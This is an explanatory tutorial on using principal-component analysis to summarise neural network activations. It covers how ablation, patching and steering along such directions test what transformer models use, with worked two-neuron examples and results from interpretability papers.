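# Low-dimensional summaries of neural network behaviour for editing and ablation

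## Neurons, directions and interventions

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, and in a large language model the list has thousands of entries for roughly every word of text. A low-dimensional summary replaces each list with a few numbers that keep most of the variation between inputs. The most common way to compute one is principal-component analysis (PCA), a statistical method that finds the directions along which data varies most.

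Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks, use low-dimensional summaries to see how a network sorts its inputs. They also remove a summary dimension, or replace its value with the value from another input, and check whether the output changes. Both interventions refine cruder methods that replace a whole neuron or layer, and most of the difficulties already occur with those methods.

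### Activations and directions

A layer's activation, or activation vector, is the list of numbers it produces for one input. In a language model, a layer produces one for every token (a word or a piece of a word). A neuron is one coordinate of that vector. If a layer with three neurons produces (3, 1, −2) for a photograph of a dog, the first neuron has the value 3 on that photograph.

A direction is a weighted mix of neurons, scaled so that the squares of the weights add up to one. The direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) mixes the first two neurons and ignores the third. The dot product gives the value of an activation along a direction by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. For the activation (3, 1, −2), this is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × (−2) = 2.6. A single neuron is a direction with one weight equal to 1 and the others equal to 0. Several directions span a subspace, the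 set of all their mixes.

Researchers study combinations of neurons, and not only single neurons, partly because the properties they care about often lie along these combinations. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) cite the well-known finding that in some word embeddings the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", gives roughly the vector for "queen", as if gender had a direction of its own. They reserve the word "neuron" for coordinates that the architecture makes special, usually because a nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately. If nothing in the architecture makes the coordinates special, they are arbitrary. One could apply an invertible linear transformation to the activations, undo it in the weights that follow, and get a model that behaves identically but has completely different coordinates.

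### Inside a transformer

Most of the networks discussed below are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer first converts each token into a vector. Every layer then adds something to that vector, and the running sum is the residual stream. Leaving out a rescaling step, one round looks like this:

$$x' = x + \mathrm{Attn}(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x' + \mathrm{MLP}(x')$$

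In Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, $x$ has 4,096 entries per token. After the last round, the model converts the stream into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these logits into probabilities for the next token.

The attention layer (Attn) moves information between positions in the text. At each token it computes how much weight to give to that token and each earlier one, and it adds a correspondingly weighted mix of information from those positions. It does this through several attention heads, which work in parallel and whose outputs simply add up. The MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron", also called a feed-forward layer) works on each position separately. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) writes it as a sum over neurons:

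$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \sigma(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Each MLP neuron takes the dot product of its input with a fixed vector $k_i$, applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$, multiplies another fixed vector $v_i$ by the result, and adds the product to the stream. The neuron's activation therefore depends on its input along one direction, and its output lies along a different one. We use "module" to mean a part of the network such as an attention layer, an MLP layer or a single head.

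The residual stream has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons writing to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) note in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model the preceding neurons outnumber the dimensions by a hundred to one. Some of what layers add to the stream is also temporary. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the additions of neighbouring layers using cosine similarity (the dot product of two vectors after scaling both to length one, so that −1 means exactly opposite). In five of seven model families, the average for adjacent layers was about −0.2, which means that each layer, on average, cancelled some of what the previous layer had added. A recording of the stream at one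 depth therefore includes some material that the next layer will remove.

### Summarising behaviour

To summarise a network's behaviour, researchers run many inputs through it, record one layer's activations for each input, and stack them in a table with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. They then project each row onto a few directions, which leaves one column per direction. For 10,000 tokens of text, Llama's residual stream at one layer gives a 10,000 by 4,096 table, and projecting onto ten directions reduces it to 10,000 by 10. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) applies this method to images, taking its directions either from the neurons or from an algorithm such as PCA.

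The rows can hold the model's responses instead of its internal states. For a list of factual statements, the logit of "True" minus the logit of "False" already summarises the model's response to each statement in one number.

This method doesn't involve the later layers, so it can find a direction that separates the inputs well but that the rest of the network doesn't use. Determining whether the network uses the direction requires an intervention.

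### Ablation

Ablation removes the information that a neuron or module carries about the current input. The network still needs some number in that place, so the experimenter has to choose one. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, give the usual options, writing $f(x)$ for the activation on input $x$:

- zero ablation: $f(x) \leftarrow 0$
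- mean ablation: $f(x) \leftarrow$ the average of $f$ over a reference set of inputs
- resample ablation: $f(x) \leftarrow f(\tilde{x})$, the value on some other input $\tilde{x}$ (they call it interchange ablation)

For a neuron this replaces one number, for a module the whole output vector.

A household heating controller shows how much the choice of replacement value matters. Suppose an engineer wants to know what the indoor thermometer contributes. She can replace its reading with a constant 0 °C, a constant 19 °C (the average over the year), or the reading from another day picked at random. If she uses 0 °C, the boiler runs at full power, so she learns what the controller does in a freezing house but little about how it would work without a thermometer.

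Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two effects of ablation: deletion, which is the loss of information about the input, and spoofing, which is the harm from the replacement itself. The replacement may steer the later layers towards a different input or put them in a state that never came up in training. To separate the effects, they used optimal ablation, which replaces a component's output with the constant that does the least damage. They tested it on indirect object identification, a standard task in which the small language model GPT-2 has to finish sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with the right name. On this task, most of the damage measured by the ordinary methods came from spoofing. For the median attention head or MLP layer, the damage under optimal ablation was 33.0% of the damage under mean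 ablation, 17.7% of that under resample ablation and 11.1% of that under zero ablation.

Zero ablation comes out worst, unsurprisingly, since zero is an arbitrary value for the model, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes. For single neurons, *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) proposes the most frequent value instead, because the values of many neurons cluster around a peak. Mean and resample ablation stay closer to the network's usual range, but Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that both remove only the information that varies across the reference inputs. If every reference sentence is in English and mentions two people, the replacement still carries that information.

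Even a sensible replacement can do damage just because it is a large change in a sensitive place. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) controls for this by taking the change that mean ablation makes to a module's output, shuffling it across the coordinates, and applying the shuffled version instead. The shuffled change has the same size and enters at the same point, but it no longer has any relation to what the module computed. In the smallest MambaVision model, an image classifier that combines attention layers with layers called Mamba mixers, the real ablation of a module lowered accuracy on 50,000 images by 0.34 percentage points on average. The shuffled change lowered it by almost exactly as much, with a 90% interval for the difference from −0.044 to +0.016 points. In DeiT-Small, a plain vision transformer, real ablations lowered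 accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than shuffled ones. The control can therefore detect damage from losing what a module computed, but ablating a single MambaVision module does so little damage that the gap could not have been large in that model.

### Patching

Patching also replaces an activation, but with its value on another input that the experimenter chose to differ in one respect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give an example in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. The experimenter runs a language model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the output of one MLP layer, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", replaces that layer's output with the saved one, and lets the later layers run as usual. If the logit of "Paris" rises and that of "Rome" falls, the layer's output carried some information about which landmark the prompt named. Both prompts are English statements about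 a building's location, so the patch does not change that information. Patching from an Italian sentence about the Colosseum would test for information about language instead.

The method also works outside text. Cirillo and colleagues patched a transformer that classifies sounds from spectrograms. They took the output of the first feed-forward module on a recording of a vacuum cleaner and inserted it while the network processed a recording of rain. The logit for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the prediction changed to "vacuum cleaner". Patching only the second or only the third feed-forward module also changed the prediction.

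That experiment shows that each of the three modules is sufficient to change the answer. Testing whether the network needs any one of them to recognise a vacuum cleaner requires the reverse patch, from rain into vacuum cleaner. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching in the two directions can give different results. Corrupting one of two modules changes nothing if either is enough to produce the answer, and restoring one changes nothing if the answer requires both.

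Patching results also depend on the choice of the second input. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared two ways of corrupting a factual prompt in GPT-2 XL, replacing the subject with a similar one and adding random noise to it. Noise made the middle MLP layers appear to store the fact, with a peak effect two to five times as high as with replacement. They suspect that noise pushes the model outside its normal operation, and they recommend replacing the subject instead.

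A patch can be as small as one neuron. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct to judge pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed only in the attribute they asserted. They replaced the value of one neuron in layer 18 with its value on the other statement in the pair. The model's margin for the correct verdict, summed over the pair, fell by 52.7%, from 7.78 to 3.67 logits.

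They also put every kind of replacement on a single scale, the "dose" λ. It is +1 when the neuron keeps its own value, −1 when it takes the value from the opposite statement, and 0 halfway between, where the neuron no longer distinguishes true from false. Setting the neuron to zero or to its mean gives a λ that varies from prompt to prompt, so the same ablation may weaken the signal on one prompt and reverse it on another.

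### Compensation by later layers

An ablated module can look less important than it is because other modules compensate for its loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) resampled the output of single attention layers in a language model with 7 billion parameters. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the answer. According to a figure that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, such compensation offsets about 70% of the loss.

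Ahmad and colleagues doubt that anything gets repaired. They weakened the signal from the main neurons step by step and measured what later parts of the model contributed to the verdict. For 68 of the 81 directions they checked (most of them neurons), the contribution followed a straight line, $E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$, and in 52 of those 68 the slope γ was negative. The directions they single out among the 52 push against the verdict in the intact model and push less as the signal weakens, which looks like repair. The evidence comes mainly from one true-or-false task in four models, plus some attention heads in GPT-2, so it may not cover every case of compensation.

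Ablating modules one at a time understates their combined effect. Kousar and Zia found that the performance drop from removing all the modules of one type from MambaVision was 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the drops from removing each module separately.

### Measuring the effect

To say how much an intervention changed, researchers compare the output before and after. The common measures differ in what they can miss.

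| Measure | Definition | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | share of inputs with the right top answer | shifts too small to change the top answer |
| Predictions flipped | share of inputs whose top answer changes | small shifts; whether the change was for the better |
| Loss | average of −log(probability of the correct token) | which rival answers gained or lost |
| Perplexity | e raised to the loss | the same as loss |
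| Logit difference | logit of the right answer minus logit of a chosen wrong one | effects on all other answers |
| KL divergence | gap between the full output distributions before and after | whether the change matters for the task |

An edit can flip many predictions without changing accuracy. If, out of 100 answers, it makes ten right ones wrong and ten wrong ones right, accuracy stays the same but 20% of predictions have flipped. Perplexity puts the loss on a more intuitive scale. A loss of 2.0 is a perplexity of about 7.4, roughly the uncertainty of choosing among seven equally likely tokens.

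Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most as a metric for patching. A logit difference of 3 between "Rome" and "Paris" makes "Rome" about 20 times as probable as "Paris". Modules add their outputs to the residual stream, and the logits depend almost linearly on the stream, so each module's contribution to the logit difference is easy to calculate. Probabilities don't have this near-linear relationship, and adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. However, a patch that breaks the model pushes all answers towards equal probability, which the logit difference counts as an improvement if the unpatched model favoured the wrong answer.

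Researchers often rescale the logit difference so that the spoiled run scores 0 and the intact run scores 1. A related score measures the faithfulness of a circuit, a subset of modules thought to account for a behaviour. Researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and report the percentage of the original logit difference that remains. Miller and colleagues compared seven well-known studies and found that no two made the same choices about what to replace, what to replace it with, and at which tokens. When they varied such choices for the same circuit, the score often changed significantly.

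The same choices arise when we replace only an activation's component along one direction, but we must also choose the direction. PCA selects directions by how much the activations vary along them, without using the output. When does changing a few summary dimensions change the behaviour they seem to describe, and when it does, is the supposed explanation correct?

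## How principal-component analysis summarises activations

Principal-component analysis takes a table of recorded activations and returns an ordered list of directions. It needs no training or labels, so two analysts using the same table get the same directions. The directions depend on which activations the analysts include and how they rescale them first, often more than one would expect from a method with so few settings.

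### The algorithm

For a table of $N$ activations with $d$ entries each, an analyst proceeds as follows:

1. Average the rows to get the mean activation $\mu$, and subtract $\mu$ from every row. Call the result $X$.
2. Compute the covariance matrix $C = \frac{1}{N} X^\top X$, which has $d$ rows and $d$ columns. Its diagonal holds the variance of each neuron, and the other entries measure how pairs of neurons vary together.
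3. Find the eigenvectors of $C$, the unit vectors $v_j$ that $C$ stretches without turning, so that $C v_j = \lambda_j v_j$. They are orthogonal to each other, and the eigenvalue $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the activations along $v_j$.
4. Sort the eigenvectors by eigenvalue, largest first, and keep the first $k$.

These $k$ eigenvectors are the principal components. They reduce an activation $a$ to $k$ numbers, its scores, and the scores give back an approximation of the original:

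$$z_j = (a - \mu) \cdot v_j, \qquad \hat{a} = \mu + \sum_{j=1}^{k} z_j v_j$$

The variance along any unit vector $v$ is $v^\top C v$. No direction has more variance than $v_1$, and no direction orthogonal to $v_1$ has more than $v_2$. One can also define PCA as the method that minimises the average squared error of $\hat{a}$. The course notes of SOCR, a statistics teaching site at the University of Michigan, derive PCA both ways and prove that the answers agree. They agree because, by Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance of an activation from the mean splits into a part inside the chosen subspace and a part outside it, so maximising the first minimises the second.

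Software usually computes the singular value decomposition $X = U S V^\top$ rather than the covariance matrix. The columns of $V$ are the principal components, and $\lambda_j = s_j^2 / N$, where $s_j$ is the $j$-th singular value. With either method, the sign of a component is arbitrary, since $-v_j$ fits as well as $v_j$. If two eigenvalues are nearly equal, a small change in the inputs can rotate the two components within the plane they span, so the plane is more reliable than either direction.

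### Two neurons and four inputs

Take a layer with two neurons whose activations on four inputs are (6, 4), (4, 6), (2, 0) and (0, 2). The mean is (3, 3), and subtracting it leaves (3, 1), (1, 3), (−1, −3) and (−3, −1). Each neuron has a variance of (9 + 1 + 1 + 9)/4 = 5, and the product of the two entries averages 3, so

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 3 \\ 3 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying $C$ by (1, 1) gives (8, 8), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (2, −2), so these two directions are the principal components, with variances 8 and 2. Scaled to length one, they are about (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The first measures how active the two neurons are together, and the second measures which is more active.

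If the analyst keeps only the first component, the scores are 2.83, 2.83, −2.83 and −2.83, and the approximated activations are (5, 5), (5, 5), (1, 1) and (1, 1). The summary separates the first two inputs from the last two and loses the difference within each pair.

### Explained variance and effective dimension

The explained variance of a component is its share of the total variance, $\lambda_j / \sum_i \lambda_i$. In the example, the first component explains 8/(8 + 2) = 80% of the variance. The cumulative explained variance is the sum of the shares of the first $k$ components. A common rule is to keep enough components to reach some threshold, such as 95%. One alternative that SOCR teaches is parallel analysis, which keeps only components with more variance than PCA finds in comparable random data.

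A threshold is a blunt way to count dimensions. At 95% the example needs two components, and it would still need two if the variances were 8 and 8. The effective dimension, which many papers call the participation ratio, takes the whole list of eigenvalues into account:

$$D = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

If $m$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, $D$ is exactly $m$. For the two neurons, $D = 10^2/(8^2 + 2^2) = 100/68 \approx 1.47$. Adding a tiny eigenvalue barely changes $D$ but raises the matrix's rank by one. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier result that the first $D$ components typically explain 70–80% of the variance. An analyst who rounds $D$ to a whole number and keeps that many components should therefore expect to lose a fifth or more of the variance.

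Too few inputs make $D$ too small. For $P$ inputs, $Q$ neurons and a true effective dimension $D$, Chun and colleagues derive the approximation

$$\frac{1}{D_{\text{measured}}} \approx \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{Q} + \frac{1}{D}$$

under the assumption that the activations have similar lengths and that all three numbers are large. With 100 inputs, 4,096 neurons and a true value of 100, the measured value is about 49. The bias comes from terms in the calculation that multiply an input by itself, and their corrected estimator averages only over distinct inputs. They tried it on a Llama 3 model with 483 sentences in each of nine languages. Given a tenth of the sentences, the ordinary formula came out far too low, although it still showed the effective dimension rising towards the middle layers and falling again afterwards. Comparing layers is therefore safer than quoting a number, as long as every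 layer gets the same inputs.

### Choices that change the answer

The analyst makes several decisions before running the algorithm, and these decisions can reverse the result even with only two neurons. The table gives the first component for different treatments of the same four activations. The "pairs" are the first two inputs and the last two.

| What goes into PCA | First component | Explained variance |
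|---|---|---|
| All four activations, centred | (1, 1) | 80% |
| The same without subtracting the mean | (1, 1) | 93% |
| Each activation scaled to length one, then centred | (1, −1) | 94% |
| Second neuron multiplied by ten, then centred | (0.06, 1) | 99% |
| Only the first two inputs, centred | (1, −1) | 100% |
| The average of each pair, centred | (1, 1) | 100% |
| The difference within each pair, not centred | (1, −1) | 100% |

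**Token positions.** In a language model, the analyst must choose which tokens to record, and the first token can dominate the results if it is included. Many models produce massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few neurons at a few positions. These affect PCA much as multiplying a neuron by ten does in the table. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the effect in the middle layers of ten models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first component explained 97% of the variance with the first position included and 3% without it. In Qwen-2.5-7B, it still explained 99.7% without the first position, so dropping the first token does not always solve the problem.

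When one direction is that dominant, a high explained variance is weak evidence that the other directions are captured well. Delisle and Tan trained sparse autoencoders, which rebuild each activation from a few out of many learned directions, on Qwen's activations. The autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the first component. They recommend removing that component before training and adding it back afterwards.

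Even when all activations come from the same token position, the first component may measure only the length of the vectors. In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) ran 85 prompts containing coherent, contradictory or paradoxical statements through Gemma 3 4B and recorded the residual stream at the last token of each. At layer 12, the first component explained 92.2% of the variance, and its scores correlated with vector length at 0.99995. After Lee scaled each vector to length one, the first component's share of the variance fell to 26.1%. One reason to scale first is that a transformer's modules receive the residual stream through a rescaling step that largely cancels its length. Another kind of scaling divides each neuron's values by their standard deviation. This stops a few neurons with a large range from dominating, but it also gives a neuron that hardly varies as much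 weight as any other.

Without centring (step 1), PCA measures distance from zero instead of from the mean. The first component then tends to point towards the mean activation, which all the inputs share. In the example, the mean happens to lie along (1, 1), so skipping centring doesn't change the direction and only inflates its share from 80% to 93%. In general, the direction changes too.

The simplest option is to pool the raw activations from all inputs and use PCA to find the directions along which they vary most, but the property of interest may not be among the top components. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) pooled sentences in two languages, took the activation at each final token, and kept 150 components. It then used the language labels to choose among them by how well each separated the languages, measured by Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the spread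 within the groups).

**Paired differences.** If the inputs come in matched pairs, such as true and false versions of the same statement, the analyst can subtract one activation from the other in each pair and run PCA on the differences. The subtraction cancels whatever the two activations have in common. However, centring the differences removes any shift that is identical in every pair, which is usually what the analyst is looking for. In the example, both differences are (2, −2), so centring leaves only zeros. To avoid this, the analyst should skip the centring or reverse the order of subtraction in a random half of the pairs.

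Averaging the activations in each class before running PCA removes the variation within classes, which can expose a pattern that PCA on the raw activations misses. *Fresh in memory* (2025) fine-tuned a language model on one dataset and then on another to see whether its activations encode which came first. In a PCA of all the activations, the two datasets overlapped completely along the first two components, and the first ten components together explained less than 30% of the variance. The dataset averages did show the order, and a linear classifier could also detect it in individual activations.

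Averages are noisy, however, and the noise affects the count of dimensions. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) gives the correction for averages that each cover $n$ contexts, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a token's activation between contexts:

$$C_{\text{measured}} \approx C_{\text{true}} + \frac{\sigma^2}{n} I$$

The extra term adds the same amount to every eigenvalue, which makes them more equal and raises the effective dimension. Adding 2 to both variances in the two-neuron example would raise it from 1.47 to 1.69. Sampling error has the opposite effect because it makes the large eigenvalues too large and the small ones too small. Across the training runs in that study, $\sigma^2$ varied by a factor of 700, so comparing uncorrected effective dimensions between models could be badly misleading. The study's remedy is to split the contexts in half, average each half separately, and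 compute the covariance between the two sets of averages.

### Counting the dimensions a transformer uses

For most networks, nobody knows how many dimensions PCA should find. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) built training data for which they could work out the number in advance.

The data came from five independent random processes. Each has a hidden state that one can only infer from the symbols the process emits, and the best possible predictor of its next symbol has to keep track of two numbers. For three of the processes, two numbers are enough to describe the probabilities of three hidden states, because the probabilities must add up to one. At every step, the five symbols together determine one of 432 tokens. The transformer receives only this token, with nothing to indicate that "token 347", for example, stands for a combination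 of five symbols.

A network could track the five processes by storing two numbers for each, which takes 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions, or by storing a probability for every combination of hidden states, which takes $3^5 - 1 = 242$. Both predict equally well when the processes are independent, so the training objective does not distinguish between them. PCA should need 10 components to explain 95% of the variance in the first case and 135 in the second.

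Summarising the activations took about 100 principal components before training and 11 by the end. The main model's residual stream had only 120 dimensions, too few to hold the larger representation, but a model with 480 dimensions gave a similar result.

The total doesn't show that each process has its own two dimensions. To check this, Shai and colleagues held four processes fixed, varied the fifth, and subtracted the mean separately for each setting of the other four. This left the variation due to one process, and PCA on it gave a candidate subspace. The five subspaces needed 14 dimensions when counted separately and 12 when pooled, so they shared few directions. Centring within groups was essential because subtracting a single overall mean would have left the differences between the fixed settings in the data.

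The researchers then replaced a fraction of the tokens with random ones. This makes the beliefs about the five processes depend on each other, so a ten-dimensional representation loses some predictive information. At every noise level, the transformer still compressed its activations to about ten dimensions early in training, though with heavy noise it later expanded into more. Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers are biased towards representing parts separately, even when this makes their predictions somewhat worse. Recurrent networks, an older architecture, showed the same tendency less sharply. One with 32 dimensions needed about 10 components, and one with 64 needed about 16.

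These are small models trained on artificial data, and the count would be harder to interpret in a large language model. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a single component passes the 95% threshold when the first token is included. The measure that worked well on the synthetic task would therefore make this model look one-dimensional.

### Shapes that PCA produces by itself

Researchers often plot the first two components against each other and look for structure, but some of the most striking shapes also appear in random data.

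Consider a random walk, in which every position is the previous one plus a random step. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what PCA finds when the walk has many steps and the space has far more dimensions than that. The score on component $k$ after $t$ of $n$ steps follows a cosine, and its explained variance depends only on $k$:

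$$z_k(t) \propto \cos\left(\frac{\pi k t}{n}\right), \qquad \text{explained variance} = \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}$$

The first component explains about 61% of the variance, the second 15%, and the first twelve together 95%. The effective dimension calculated from these shares is exactly 2.5, even though the walk takes each step in a new direction.

This happens because the squared distance between two positions grows with the number of steps between them. The start and the end are furthest apart, so the first component runs from one to the other. The second contrasts the middle of the walk with both ends. Since $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$, plotting the second component against the first gives a parabola. Other pairs give more elaborate Lissajous curves, which a point traces when it oscillates at different rates horizontally and vertically. In a simulation of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions,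 the plots matched the predicted curves closely.

Plots of a network's weights over the course of training often show a smooth arc. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million weights, and compared its path with a random walk. The random walk produced a very similar arc, but the first component explained more of the variance in the network's path than a random walk predicts, especially late in training. This extra variance suggests that the weights drifted in a consistent direction.

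The same problem can arise with activations. The residual stream is a running sum, so PCA on one token's activations across successive layers will probably show some curvature even if the network does nothing interesting. Running PCA on a simulated random walk with steps of the same sizes would show how much curvature to expect.

PCA can find waves even in signals that do not follow a random walk. In *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023), Shinn showed that the signals only need to be smooth in time or space, or to be shifted copies of one another. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, compare this to a low-pass filter, which keeps the slow waves in a signal and discards the fast ones. If the covariance between two points depends only on the distance between them, the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix are waves, whatever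 the data describe. Park (2024), in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, derives this connection for physical systems on a grid whose statistics are the same everywhere.

Shifts create extra components in a slightly different way. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* considers brain cells that all respond with the same bell-shaped signal $z(t)$, recorded in separate sessions so that each response starts a little early or late. For a small shift $\tau$,

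$$z(t + \tau) \approx z(t) + \tau z'(t)$$

The true signal is one-dimensional, but the shifts add a second principal component shaped like the signal's derivative, and larger shifts add further components. An analyst could easily mistake these components for separate signals.

PCA uses only the mean and covariance of the data, so it can't distinguish datasets that share both. Dyer and Kording illustrate this with three sets of points in a plane that have identical principal components. One is an oval cloud, which the components describe completely. The other two are a group of overlapping clouds that aren't at right angles to each other and a line drawing of a dinosaur.

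## Turning a subspace into an ablation, a patch or a steering vector

To test whether a network uses a principal component, an experimenter changes the activation along that component, leaves the rest alone, and lets the later layers run. The same arithmetic works for any direction or subspace, however the experimenter found it.

### The formulas

Write $h$ for an activation with $d$ entries and $\mu$ for the mean activation. Put the $k$ directions of interest side by side as the columns of a matrix $V$. If the directions are orthonormal (at right angles to each other and of length one), $V^\top(h-\mu)$ is the list of $k$ scores from PCA, and multiplying by $V$ turns the scores back into a vector with $d$ entries. $VV^\top$ therefore takes a vector and returns the part of it that lies in the subspace. With $I$ for the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is, this splits the activation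 into three terms:

$$h = \mu + VV^\top(h-\mu) + (I - VV^\top)(h-\mu)$$

The middle term is what the summary records about this input, and the last term is what it leaves out. Mean ablation of the subspace drops the middle term:

$$h \leftarrow h - VV^\top(h-\mu)$$

Dropping the last term instead keeps only the subspace, which gives the PCA approximation $\hat{a}$ from the previous section:

$$h \leftarrow \mu + VV^\top(h-\mu)$$

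Patching from input A into input B removes B's middle term and inserts A's. The mean cancels, so a patch doesn't need one:

$$h_B \leftarrow h_B - VV^\top(h_B-\mu) + VV^\top(h_A-\mu) = h_B + VV^\top(h_A - h_B)$$

Steering adds a multiple of a single direction $v$ and erases nothing:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

Replacing $\mu$ with zero in the first formula gives zero ablation, $h - VV^\top h$. Zero ablation risks the spoofing described earlier whenever the average activation has a large component in the subspace.

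The ablation and patching formulas depend only on the subspace, because rotating the columns of $V$ within it leaves $VV^\top$ unchanged. They therefore give the same result even when two directions in the subspace have nearly equal eigenvalues and PCA can't reliably separate them. The columns have to be orthonormal, because otherwise $VV^\top$ counts their overlap twice.

The strength α means little by itself, because residual stream vectors are much longer in some layers and models than in others. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) divides the length of the added vector by the average length of the residual stream vectors at that layer, so that strengths can be compared across models.

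### Interventions on the two-neuron example

Suppose the layer after the two neurons computes $x_1 - x_2$, the first neuron's value minus the second's. On the four inputs it gives 2, −2, 2 and −2. The table shows the effect of mean-ablating each principal component.

| Activation | Output | First component ablated | Output | Second component ablated | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 4) | 2 | (4, 2) | 2 | (5, 5) | 0 |
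| (4, 6) | −2 | (2, 4) | −2 | (5, 5) | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 2 | (4, 2) | 2 | (1, 1) | 0 |
| (0, 2) | −2 | (2, 4) | −2 | (1, 1) | 0 |

Ablating the first component removes 80% of the variance but doesn't change the output, because the output depends only on the second component, which explains the other 20%.

To patch the second component from (2, 0) into (4, 6), we take the difference between the two activations, (−2, −6), and keep the part along (1, −1), which is (2, −2). Adding that to (4, 6) gives (6, 4), and the output changes from −2 to 2. Patching the first component instead gives (0, 2), and the output stays at −2.

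Steering (4, 6) along the second component with α = 2.83 also gives (6, 4). But the same steering vector turns (6, 4) into (8, 2). The output is then 6, three times the largest output for any of the four inputs. A patch sets the component to a value it had on some input, while steering can push it beyond its usual range.

### Folding an ablation into the weights

Experimenters usually ablate with a few lines of extra code that run on every forward pass. For a module whose last step is a matrix multiplication, they can change the weights once instead. If the module adds $Wc + b$ to the residual stream, where $c$ is its internal activation, the weights that ablate the subspace from its output are

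$$W' = (I - VV^\top)W, \qquad b' = (I - VV^\top)b + VV^\top\mu$$

with $\mu$ now standing for the module's own mean output. For a single direction, the change to $W$ is the rank-one matrix $-vv^\top W$. In the two-neuron example, $I - vv^\top$ for the second component has ½ in all four places, so the edited weights give both neurons the average of their two original values, and (6, 4) becomes (5, 5).

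Constant steering is even easier to fold in, since adding $\alpha v$ to the bias is enough. A patch can't be folded in this way because it depends on a second input.

*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) proves that editing one module's weights gives the same values everywhere in the network as projecting that module's output during the run. In five small transformers, the two methods' outputs differed by at most 0.000008 logits, which is rounding error next to typical outputs of 4 to 8 logits.

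However, the other modules can still write along the same direction. For example, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) projects subspaces out of the matrices that chosen attention and MLP layers use to write to the stream. The edit is exact for those matrices, but the remaining layers can put the same information back. Ablating the stream itself at one layer has the same weakness because every later layer adds to the full stream, as *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) points out.

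Keeping a direction out of the residual stream requires either projecting it out of everything that writes to the stream, including the token embeddings, or repeating the ablation throughout the forward pass. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) repeats it at the input, midpoint and output of every layer. For zero ablation the two approaches are equivalent, because a sum of vectors with no component along $v$ has no component along $v$.

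### Necessity and sufficiency

Ablation tests whether the information in the subspace is necessary for the behaviour. Patching and steering test whether changing that information is sufficient to change the behaviour. In the two-neuron example, the second component passes both tests and the first fails both.

Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, ran both kinds of test on one direction in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. When prompted to write something mildly at odds with its trained values, such as a message with an unkind premise, the model sometimes answers and sometimes responds with a clarifying question. To find the direction, Jalal-Kamali took the residual stream at layer 40 of 80, just before the response began, and subtracted the average for prompts the model answered from the average for prompts that led to a clarifying question.

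On 50 prompts held out from that calculation, the model asked for clarification 40% of the time. Steering along the direction raised this rate to 86%, and steering against it lowered the rate to 0%. At these extremes, the added vector had about the same norm as the residual stream. Ablating the direction at all 80 layers reduced the number of clarifying questions from 21 to 9 out of 50. When Jalal-Kamali swapped the two halves of the data and repeated the ablation, the number fell from 23 to 5. The direction is therefore sufficient for the behaviour and accounts for most, but not all, of it.

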